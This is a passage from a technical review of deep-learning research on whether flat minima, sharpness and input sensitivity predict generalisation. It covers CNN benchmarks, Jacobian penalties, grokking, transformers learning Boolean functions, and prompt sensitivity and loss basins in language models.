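| Average over factors | – | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.15 | −0.43 |
| All networks pooled | – | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.08 | −0.54 |

A pooled τ of 0.48 means that scaled sharpness ranked 74% of all pairs correctly. Its average τ over factors is high for this task, since even the true generalisation gap, with random noise of two percentage points added, averaged only 0.49.

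Granziol found, as did Mason-Williams and colleagues, that weight decay sharpened minima under cross-entropy, which would make sharpness a poor guide to the benefits of weight decay. Here, sharpness predicted those benefits well. Confidence could not distort the measure much, because the networks stopped at nearly the same training loss and the measure counts errors instead of using the curvature of the loss. This supports the view that the earlier findings came partly from confidence.

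The spectral measure ranked most pairs of networks in the wrong order. For a ReLU network, the product of spectral norms is an upper bound on the steepest slope anywhere in input space, so this result is further evidence that sensitivity far from the data does little to predict generalisation.

The shared-cause problem remains. When only the learning rate varied, sharpness predicted the gap about as well as the learning rate did (0.76 against 0.73), as one would expect if sharpness merely reflected the learning rate. Jiang and colleagues therefore also used an early form of the information score from the 2020 prediction competition, holding up to two factors fixed and taking the lowest score over all choices of those factors.

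Scaled sharpness removed at least 5.4% of the uncertainty about which of two networks has the larger generalisation gap, compared with 2.4% for the path norm and 0.01% for random numbers. The true gap with five points of noise added removed 5.0%. Sharpness therefore carries some information about the gap that no pair of training factors accounts for. But the other five factors still varied, and any of them could have affected both sharpness and the gap.

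### No measure works in every setting

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) looks for the setting in which each measure performs worst, because an average can hide a consistent failure. For example, a measure that ranks networks correctly in nine settings and always wrongly in a tenth has an average error of only 10%, but any theory based on it is wrong about the tenth setting.

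The researchers trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on images of house numbers, then compared pairs of configurations that differed in one respect: learning rate, depth, width, dataset or number of training examples. They trained each configuration with ten random seeds, so each comparison covered 100 pairs of networks. They discarded comparisons in which the difference in generalisation was too small to distinguish from noise. In total, they made about 1.6 million rankings with 24 measures.

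Every measure, including the sharpness-based ones, had at least one setting in which it always predicted the wrong direction. Most measures correctly predicted that more training data would reduce the gap, though some based on weight size failed to predict even this for small networks. The effect of depth was much harder to predict. One flatness measure did well when depth rose from three to four but failed completely from four to five. Nearly all its failures with depth came from CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted badly.

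Width could hardly be tested because it made so little difference to generalisation. Only 328 of 4,000 width comparisons passed the noise filter. Jiang and colleagues used no such filter, so some of their weak correlations for width may be noise.

The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because most of Jiang and colleagues' networks used dropout, Dziugaite and colleagues' did not, and the ranges of the other settings differed too. Both found that the path norm and some flatness measures do well on average. Requiring a measure never to fail is a severe test. A measure that fails it can still help to choose between similar networks, but it can't be a general explanation of why networks generalise.

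Andriushchenko and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion in 2023, using sharpness measures that correct for rescaling. They found that sharpness correlated more strongly with training settings such as the learning rate than with generalisation, so whether flatter networks did better depended on whether a higher learning rate helped in that experiment. In some of their comparisons, the sharper networks generalised better.

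### Sharpness and the Jacobian norm on the same networks

MacDonald and colleagues propose that flat minima generalise better only when flatness comes with a small input Jacobian. Their argument starts from the part of the Hessian that usually determines its largest eigenvalues, called the Gauss-Newton matrix. For one training example, its non-zero eigenvalues are those of

C · (Σₗ AₗBₗBₗᵀAₗᵀ) · Cᵀ.

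For each layer l, Bₗ contains the derivatives of the layer's output with respect to its own weights, and Aₗ contains the derivatives of the network's output with respect to the layer's output. C is the square root of the loss's second derivative with respect to the network's output. Each Aₗ is a product of the later layers' Jacobians, which also appear in the input Jacobian. MacDonald and colleagues therefore assume that, under certain conditions, a larger input Jacobian causes greater sharpness, and that reducing sharpness shrinks the Jacobian.

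Unlike Ma and Ying's inequality, this is an assumption and not a theorem, but they apply it throughout training and under cross-entropy. The formula also shows how it can fail:

- C shrinks as a network becomes confident, so sharpness can fall while the Jacobian grows.
- Bₗ depends on the size of the layer's inputs.
- The first layer's own Jacobian is missing from every Aₗ, so changes there can go unnoticed. This was their explanation for the smooth but sharp networks with Gaussian activations.

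When the two-weight network f(x) = b·a·x fits one example with label 1, its slope ab is 1/x and its Hessian trace, x²(a² + b²), is at least 2x. Halving the input x from 1 to 0.5 therefore raises the slope from 1 to 2 but lowers the smallest possible trace from 2 to 1. MacDonald and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained small networks on rescaled CIFAR-10 images, where shrinking the images made the Jacobian grow more and the sharpness grow less.

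They then measured sharpness, the Jacobian norm and the generalisation gap in loss for ResNet-18 and VGG-11, mostly on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Their Jacobian norm is the spectral norm, the steepest slope at a training image, and they took the largest value over a random sample of images. The table gives the usual direction of each change. Label smoothing replaces the target probability of 1 for the correct class with a slightly lower one, and mixup trains on blends of two images, with labels blended to match.

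| Change in training | Sharpness | Jacobian norm | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate | Fell | Fell | Fell |
| Smaller batches | Fell | Fell | Fell |
| SAM | Fell | Fell | Fell |
| Adding weight decay | Rose | Fell | Fell |
| Label smoothing, mixup or augmentation | No consistent fall | Fell at first | Fell |

The Jacobian norm tracked the generalisation gap better than sharpness did for every regularisation method tested. Sharpness tracked the gap well only for changes that also reduced the Jacobian norm. This fits Mason-Williams and colleagues' finding that augmentation improves accuracy without flattening the minimum, although in their experiments SAM usually raised sharpness too.

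The one clear exception was ResNet-18 at the highest learning rate, where larger batches lowered the Jacobian norm while the gap grew. This did not happen with VGG-11. MacDonald and colleagues suggest that in these ResNets the Jacobian varied more between training images, so its norm at the images underestimated its norm nearby. Their bound on test error allows for this by adding the Jacobian's variation around each image to its norm there. They didn't measure that variation, so the explanation is untested.

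The gap in loss also grows when a network becomes more confident in its mistakes. Label smoothing and mixup discourage confidence, so part of their effect on the gap may come from lower confidence rather than fewer errors. This problem affects the learning-rate and batch-size comparisons less, because training stopped at a fixed training loss for those networks.

### Penalising the Jacobian

A measure can predict generalisation without affecting it. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a support vector machine, a linear classifier that separates two classes by the widest margin. A short weight vector indicates a wide margin, and one bound on test error depends on the vector's length. But doubling the vector after training changes no predictions, so its length has no effect on test error.

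Changing a measure directly gives better evidence than observing it. In *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019) added the squared Jacobian norm of the logits to the training loss. Computing the whole Jacobian takes one backward pass per class, so they instead drew a random unit vector v, computed the gradient of v·f(x) with respect to the image x, and multiplied its squared length by the number of classes. Averaged over v, this is exactly ‖J‖², and a single draw per image worked about as well as the full calculation.

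The table shows their results for two convolutional networks. The last column is test accuracy after training on only ten images per class.

| Data | Regularisation | Jacobian norm, all data | Accuracy, all data | Accuracy, ten per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 32.9 | 98.9% | 83.3% |
| MNIST | Weight decay | 4.6 | 99.2% | 84.3% |
| MNIST | Dropout | 21.5 | 98.6% | 83.9% |
| MNIST | Jacobian penalty | 1.1 | 99.0% | 84.5% |
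| MNIST | All three | 1.2 | 99.1% | 86.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 115.1 | 76.8% | 20.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Weight decay | 29.4 | 77.8% | 20.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Dropout | 184.2 | 80.7% | 24.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Jacobian penalty | 4.0 | 75.4% | 23.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | All three | 5.2 | 78.6% | 26.1% |

With all the CIFAR-10 training data, the penalty cut the Jacobian norm 29-fold but lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Dropout raised the norm by 60% and accuracy by 3.9 points. A lower Jacobian norm is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for better accuracy. With ten images per class, the penalty raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by about three points. This agrees with Sokolić and colleagues, who found that such penalties help most when data are scarce.

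The loss of accuracy on the full dataset may come from a penalty that was too strong. Hoffman and colleagues chose its strength on MNIST and reused it on CIFAR-10 without tuning. Sokolić and colleagues, who penalised the Jacobian of the probabilities, gained 1.6 points with all 50,000 images. Jiang and colleagues also warn that a penalty can make training harder or may duplicate what ordinary training already does, so a null result doesn't prove that a property is irrelevant.

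Penalising sensitivity improved robustness to perturbations more reliably than it improved accuracy on clean images. On MNIST, networks trained with the penalty withstood both random noise and adversarial attacks better than the others. On ImageNet, the penalty improved robustness to attacks but had no visible effect on robustness to noise.

### When the flattest solutions don't generalise

Wen and colleagues found in 2023 that flatness alone does not ensure good generalisation. Some two-layer ReLU networks do not generalise well even though they are the flattest that fit the data, with sharpness measured by the Hessian trace.

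This can happen in a small network. Let each input have eight coordinates, all +1 or −1, and let the label be the product of the first two. The network can fit the training data by memorising it, with a separate hidden unit for each training example xᵢ. This unit has weights √3·xᵢ and a bias of −7√3, so its output on xᵢ is 8√3 − 7√3 = √3. Any other input differs from xᵢ in at least one coordinate, so the unit receives at most 6√3 − 7√3 = −√3 and stays off. An outgoing weight of yᵢ/√3 makes the network output the correct label yᵢ. The network outputs zero on every input outside the training set.

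Under squared loss, the trace at interpolation is the average squared gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The one active unit contributes 3 through its outgoing weight and (1/3)·(8 + 1) = 3 through its incoming weights and bias, so the trace is 6. No network of this form can have a lower trace, because a unit with output h and outgoing weight a contributes h² + 9a², which is at least 6|ah|, and the products ah must add up to +1 or −1.

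But another network with a trace of 6 gets all 256 possible inputs right. It has four hidden units, one for each combination of signs in the first two coordinates. The unit for (+1, +1) has weights of √3 on those two coordinates, zero on the rest, and a bias of −√3. Again, exactly one unit is active on each input, with output √3. Both networks are as flat as possible, but they differ in input sensitivity. The slope at a training input has length √8 in the memorising network and √2 in the other.

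Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2026), in *Flat Minima and Generalization*, note that SAM still found solutions that generalise in some of Wen and colleagues' cases. SAM may therefore succeed for reasons other than flatness. Schliserman and colleagues prove that flat solutions can fail to generalise even when the loss is convex, or shaped like a single bowl. Their definition of flatness is very strict, requiring the training loss to be exactly zero everywhere within a distance ρ of the solution.

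Their construction starts from a problem with n training examples, each a list of 2ⁿ random bits. Every bit has its own weight, and an example's loss is half the sum of the squared weights whose bits are 1. A given bit is 0 in all n examples with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and there are 2ⁿ bits, so the chance that at least one bit is always 0 is at least about 63%. When this happens, the training data don't constrain that bit's weight. Setting the weight to 1 doesn't change the training loss, but the bit is 1 in half of new examples, and each of those then has a loss of ½.

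To make this bad solution flat, Schliserman and colleagues take the square root of the sum of squares, subtract ρ, set negative results to zero, then square and halve the result. With ρ = 0.5, the bad solution has zero training loss throughout a ball of radius 0.5 and an average loss of 0.0625 on new examples. They also add one weight that affects every example. Setting this weight to ρ and the rest to zero gives a sharp solution, at the edge of a flat region, with zero loss on both training and new examples.

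The same problem has flat solutions that generalise perfectly, such as setting every weight to zero, and a training method might still find those. But Schliserman and colleagues prove that, in a related problem, gradient descent on the worst loss within a given radius reaches a flat minimum that generalises badly if the radius is somewhat larger than ρ. Ordinary gradient descent and SGD are known to generalise optimally in this setting. SAM, which only approximates the worst nearby loss, can even reach a sharp minimum when a flat one exists.

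These are worst cases, and the number of weights they need grows exponentially with the number of examples. For 100 examples, it is more than 10³⁰. The theorems refute the claim that flatness always suffices, but they don't show how often it fails in practice.

### Blocking flat solutions during grokking

Grokking is a delay between fitting the training data and generalising. For instance, a small network learning addition modulo a fixed number may fit every training example early on but reach high test accuracy only many thousands of steps later. The delay lets researchers study what changes in a network between memorising and generalising.

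In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025), Han, Adilova and colleagues used this delay to compare flatness with neural collapse, in which the internal representations of each class shrink towards a single point. According to the summary in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, both appeared at about the time the networks began to generalise, but only relative flatness consistently predicted generalisation. Training networks with a term that pushed them away from flat solutions significantly delayed generalisation, but manipulating neural collapse did not.

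This intervenes on flatness, so it's potentially stronger evidence than a correlation. But Opazo found a flaw in the term. Adding a shared vector to every row of the last layer changes the term's value without changing any prediction, because the term uses the same simplified version of relative flatness as the robustness certificate that Opazo refuted.

Pushing this measure up enlarges the last layer's weights and makes the predictions less confident. The push towards lower confidence is proportional to the squared weights. If a shared vector makes the squared weights 100 times as large, that push becomes 100 times as strong, even though the network computes the same function. Opazo proves that changing the overall strength of the term can't generally correct this, because the balance between the two effects has changed.

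Opazo tested the consequences on 45 pairs of networks. The two networks in each pair made identical predictions, but a shared vector had raised the flatness measure of one of them 100-fold. The pairs included transformers trained on modular addition and multiplication, fully connected networks trained on subtraction, and ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. After one training step with the flawed term, the two networks differed in every pair. The subtraction networks disagreed on 15% to 21% of their predictions, and some probabilities differed by at least 0.99 in the fully trainable ResNets.

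Subtracting the average row from the last layer's weights before computing the measure removes the shared vector. With this repair, the two networks in each pair stayed the same to within rounding error. The 100-fold shift is deliberately extreme, since the shared vector is small in normally trained networks. But the flawed term makes this vector grow, by the same factor at each step if nothing else changes. At 1% per step, it would grow about 21,000-fold in 1,000 steps.

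Opazo then asked whether the original finding holds in longer training. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with the flawed term averaged 10.6 points lower test accuracy than matched controls over five runs. After Opazo removed the term and made scheduled changes to the optimiser, accuracy rose by 11.9 points. The term therefore suppresses generalisation, and the effect is reversible.

The claim about grokking also requires the network to fit its training data and still generalise late. Opazo required a run to fit the training data while its test accuracy was at least ten points below the control's. None of the five runs met both conditions. Three fitted the data but didn't have a large enough difference in test accuracy, and two had the difference but hadn't fitted the data. Two repaired versions of the term were also tested. One run out of five met both conditions with one version, and two out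 of five did with the other.

On modular addition, none of the runs that generalised reached Opazo's threshold of a 3,000-step delay relative to the control. Three other runs hadn't generalised after 100,000 steps, which could mean a very long delay or a failure to learn the rule. In a separate test, Opazo kept the reported flatness measure about 100 times higher in one network of each pair by changing only the shared vector. In all five pairs, both networks began to generalise at the same step, so a high value of this measure doesn't by itself delay generalisation.

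Even the repaired term only loosely approximates relative flatness. In Opazo's modular-arithmetic networks, it was more than 100 times the exact value. It also still rewards low confidence, which could slow learning whether or not flatness matters. These experiments therefore do not show whether a network has to reach a flat minimum before it can generalise.

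## Do the same links hold in transformers?

Most of the evidence so far comes from fully connected and convolutional networks that classify images. Transformer language models differ from these in two ways. Their input is text, which consists of tokens (words or pieces of words), and a token can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can be brightened. Also, Ma and Ying's inequality assumes that the network fits its training data exactly (interpolation), but the training of language models often stops long before that point.

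A transformer turns each token into a vector, called its embedding. Attention layers then add a weighted average of information from other positions to the vector at each position. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of each vector's entries from every entry and divides the results by the entries' standard deviation.

### Functions on strings of bits

When small noise isn't available, one option is to study strings of bits, where the smallest possible change is flipping one bit. A function's sensitivity at a string is the number of single-bit flips that change its output. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) describes sensitivity as a discrete analogue of smoothness.

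Parity, which records whether the number of ones is even, has sensitivity n on every string of n bits. Majority, which records whether ones outnumber zeros, has sensitivity 0 on most strings. With 25 bits, flipping one bit can change the majority only when the count is 13 to 12, as it is in 31% of strings. In those strings, 13 of the 25 possible flips change the output, so the average sensitivity over all strings is 4.0. This average grows only as √n. The function that returns the first bit has sensitivity 1 on every string.

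### Sensitive functions have sharp minima

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that a transformer computing a highly sensitive function of long inputs must be at a sharp point in weight space. If the weights are bounded, attention gives each of the n positions a share of order 1/n, so flipping one bit changes the vectors at other positions by only about 1/n. To compute parity, the model must change its output completely after the same flip. Layer normalisation can enlarge the 1/n difference to full size by dividing the vector by a standard deviation of about 1/n.

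This enlargement is fragile. Suppose that flipping a bit switches a vector between u/n and −u/n, where the entries of u have mean zero and standard deviation one. Layer normalisation turns these into u and −u. Now nudge the biases so that the vector also contains 0.01·v, where v is similar to u but at right angles to it. After normalisation, the part along u is

±(1/n) / √(1/n² + 0.01²),

which is 0.995 for n = 10 but 0.01 for n = 10,000. At the longer length, the later layers receive almost the same vector for either value of the bit. In a wide network, nearly every random nudge has this effect.

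A short calculation gives the resulting sharpness. Take two strings that differ in one bit, for which the original network outputs +1 and −1. If the perturbed network outputs the same value a for both, the squared change in output averages ½[(1 − a)² + (−1 − a)²] = 1 + a², which is at least 1. The share of all single-bit flips that change the original output is the average sensitivity divided by n. For long inputs, therefore,

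average squared change in output ≥ average sensitivity / n,

less a term that shrinks exponentially with the network's width. This holds for arbitrarily small random perturbations of the weights, provided the inputs are long enough. For parity the bound is close to 1, and for majority it goes to zero as n grows. At an interpolating minimum under squared loss, the squared change in output is also the rise in loss.

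Under Ma and Ying's inequality, a sensitive network can be flat if its first-layer weights are large. But Hahn and Rofin's bound applies to any fixed setting of the weights, so rescaling the layers can't remove the sharpness, although with larger weights it may appear only on longer inputs.

### Parity in practice

Hahn and Rofin tested the prediction on transformer encoders, in which every position can attend to the whole input. They trained ten networks for each function and each length from 4 to 30 bits. To measure sharpness, they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the weights of the networks that had fitted their function. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity. It was orders of magnitude lower, and hardly rose, for three other functions: majority, the first bit and the mean of the bits. In networks learning parity on 25 bits, sharpness jumped just as the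 loss fell to zero.

Parity becomes easy if the network outputs the running parity after each bit, because each step then depends on only two bits, the previous result and the next input. Sharpness stayed low with this method even for strings of about 300 bits. As in Mason-Williams and colleagues' experiment with concentric circles, the function the network had to compute determined the sharpness, and memorisation wasn't needed.

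In another experiment, lower sensitivity and flatter minima occurred without generalisation. Hahn and Rofin drew random functions of ten bits, trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 strings, and used the transformers' predictions to fill in the rest. The completed functions were less sensitive than the originals. New transformers trained on all 1,024 strings also reached flatter minima when they learned the completed functions than when they learned the originals. But because the original functions were random, the predictions for the unseen strings could be no better than guesses on average.

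The theorem concerns encoders with a single output, whereas most language models predict tokens one at a time and attend only to earlier positions. The theorem also describes only the loss surface, not how training moves across it.

### How long is long enough?

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, count how many strings have each level of sensitivity instead of taking the average. They prove that a transformer with L layers, vectors of dimension D and random weights almost surely has at least

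N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5)

strings of length N with zero sensitivity, once N is large enough. (This assumes that layer normalisation omits the small constant that usually prevents division by zero.) Parity has no such strings. The weights that compute it at all long lengths therefore fill no volume, and every neighbourhood of them, however small, contains weights that fail.

The same theorem rules out the first-bit function, which transformers learn reliably at moderate lengths. This may be because the theorem applies only to very long strings. With D = 4,096 and L = 32, the dimensions of the language model LLaMA 7B, the formula gives about N⁵⁹, which exceeds the total number of strings until N reaches about 530. Kövér and colleagues' experiments are more informative about practical lengths. Randomly initialised transformers had sensitivities heavily skewed towards zero, and the skew persisted after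 training.

### When low sensitivity is a handicap

A bias towards insensitive functions helps only if the correct function is insensitive too. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Zambianco and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on bit strings containing random errors, with labels computed from the error-free strings. LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads its input one token at a time, failed to recover some simple functions that the transformers recovered.

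Noise can also make the best predictor less sensitive than the target function. Suppose the label is 1 only when three bits are all 1, and each bit flips with probability 0.3. Even when the network receives three ones, the chance that all three were originally ones is 0.7³, or 34%. The best prediction is therefore 0 for every input, and this constant function has no sensitivity. Peters and colleagues show that for random functions of enough bits, the best predictor from noisy inputs is on average less sensitive than the target. In such cases their transformers learned the less sensitive function and misclassified strings without flipped bits.

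### Comparisons with other architectures

Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, extended the idea to images and text. They added Gaussian noise to one token at a time and recorded the share of tokens for which the prediction changed. For images, a token is a square patch. For text, they added the noise to the token's embedding. The table gives the results on training data. The task in MRPC and QQP is to judge whether two sentences or questions mean the same thing. RoBERTa is a transformer, and they trained it from scratch.

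| Data | Transformer | Other architectures |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.005 and 0.001 (two vision transformers) | 0.083 (ResNet-18), 0.083 (ConvMixer), 0.367 (DenseNet-121) |
| FashionMNIST | 0.010 | 0.045 (convolutional), 0.051 and 0.056 (fully connected) |
| House numbers | 0.015 | 0.052 (ResNet-18) |
| ImageNet, pretrained | 0.019 | 0.034 (ConvNeXt, convolutional) |
| MRPC | 0.002 | 0.15 (LSTM) |
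| QQP | 0.03 | 0.09 (LSTM) |

The transformer was less sensitive in every comparison, with similar accuracy on the image datasets. ConvMixer also divides images into patches but uses convolutions instead of attention, so patches alone don't explain the difference.

However, the noise was large. On the text datasets it had a variance of 15, compared with about 1 for the layer-normalised embeddings, so it practically erased the token. The measure is therefore closer to a test of whether the network can do without one word or patch than to a Jacobian norm. Attention averages over many positions, which should make the loss of one less serious. When Vasudeva and colleagues instead added weaker noise to the whole CIFAR-10 image, ResNet-18 was only about twice as sensitive as the vision transformer (0.017 against 0.008), compared with 17 times as sensitive for single patches.

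The vision transformers also did better than the convolutional networks on almost all common corruptions of CIFAR-10. Architectures differ in many ways, so an experiment that changed only the training is better evidence that sensitivity matters. Vasudeva and colleagues trained a vision transformer with a penalty on how much its output changed when they added noise to a random patch of the image. The penalty lowered sensitivity and improved accuracy on corrupted images, especially those with noise or blur.

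They checked flatness only for this pair of networks. Random noise in the weights changed the output by 39.2 on average without the penalty and by 9.0 with it. But the penalty is also lower when the logits are small, and small logits change less under any perturbation. The share of predictions that changed, which doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, fell only from 53% to 40%. The penalised network was therefore flatter, though by much less than the change in outputs suggests.

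When Vasudeva and colleagues trained a transformer on addition modulo 113, its sensitivity began to fall smoothly at about epoch 3,000, while test accuracy stayed low until about epoch 9,800. Training accuracy had already levelled off by then, so the fall in sensitivity showed progress that accuracy did not. They did not track sharpness over the same period.

### 181 vision transformers

Chen and colleagues, who derived bounds relating sharpness to the steepest slope at each input, also measured both in 181 pretrained vision transformers. They used adaptive sharpness and adjusted the slopes for the length of the input. Flatter models generally had gentler slopes, although MobileViT and FastViT models formed clusters on opposite sides of the trend. The correlation disappeared when the measures weren't adjusted for the scale of the weights and inputs.

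The models were trained with cross-entropy, but Chen and colleagues computed sharpness with squared loss after passing the logits through a sigmoid. This avoids the curvature of cross-entropy, but confidence still has some effect on the measured sharpness because the sigmoid's slope is also small for confident outputs. The bounds also require the models to be at minima of the squared loss, and they weren't. The models differed in architecture, data and training method, any of which could have changed sharpness and sensitivity together. The result extends the correlation to large transformers but provides little evidence about its cause.

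### Language models

Language models can be very sensitive to wording. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 percentage points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat. In *Brittlebench* (2026), typos and altered spacing lowered accuracy by several points even in the largest models, including Claude Opus 4.5. Paraphrases written by a language model lowered it less and occasionally raised it. A paraphrase changes more of the text than a typo does but is more like ordinary writing, so the number of altered characters poorly predicts the effect. This resembles the finding that blended images and Gaussian noise test different things.

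In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) treat rewording a prompt as a step in a continuous space. To first order, the log probability of the next token changes by at most the length of its gradient times the distance between the two prompts. This bound correlated strongly with an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. However, the bound contains no measure of flatness in the weights, and first-order estimates can fail when the step is as large as replacing one word with another.

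*Beyond Magic Words* (2025) adapts sharpness-aware minimisation to prompts, and uses "sharpness" to mean how much performance varies among prompts with similar meanings. This is a form of input sensitivity, so a correlation between it and robustness to rewording would give no information about the weights.

In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the weights of models with around seven or eight billion parameters. Benchmark scores stayed almost constant up to a certain noise level and then collapsed. This flat region, or basin, was larger in larger models. However, a small step in the worst direction destroyed every ability tested. The benchmarks count only right and wrong answers. When the researchers used likelihoods instead, the landscape was smooth and had no basin.

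They connect the basins to inputs through the embedding layer, treating a change in the input as a change in the weights, as Ma and Ying did. From this they derive a guarantee that larger basins make a smoothed version of the model more robust to changed inputs. However, text can only be changed by whole tokens, and swapping two tokens with distant embeddings may correspond to a weight change that leaves the basin, where the guarantee gives no protection.

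There is little evidence on how training choices affect flatness in language models. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) describes a trade-off in which noisier training tends to find wider basins and less noisy training finds deeper ones with lower loss. If training stops before interpolation, the flatter solution may therefore simply fit less well. None of these studies varies batch size, label noise, augmentation or activation function and measures both flatness and sensitivity to reworded text in the same language models.
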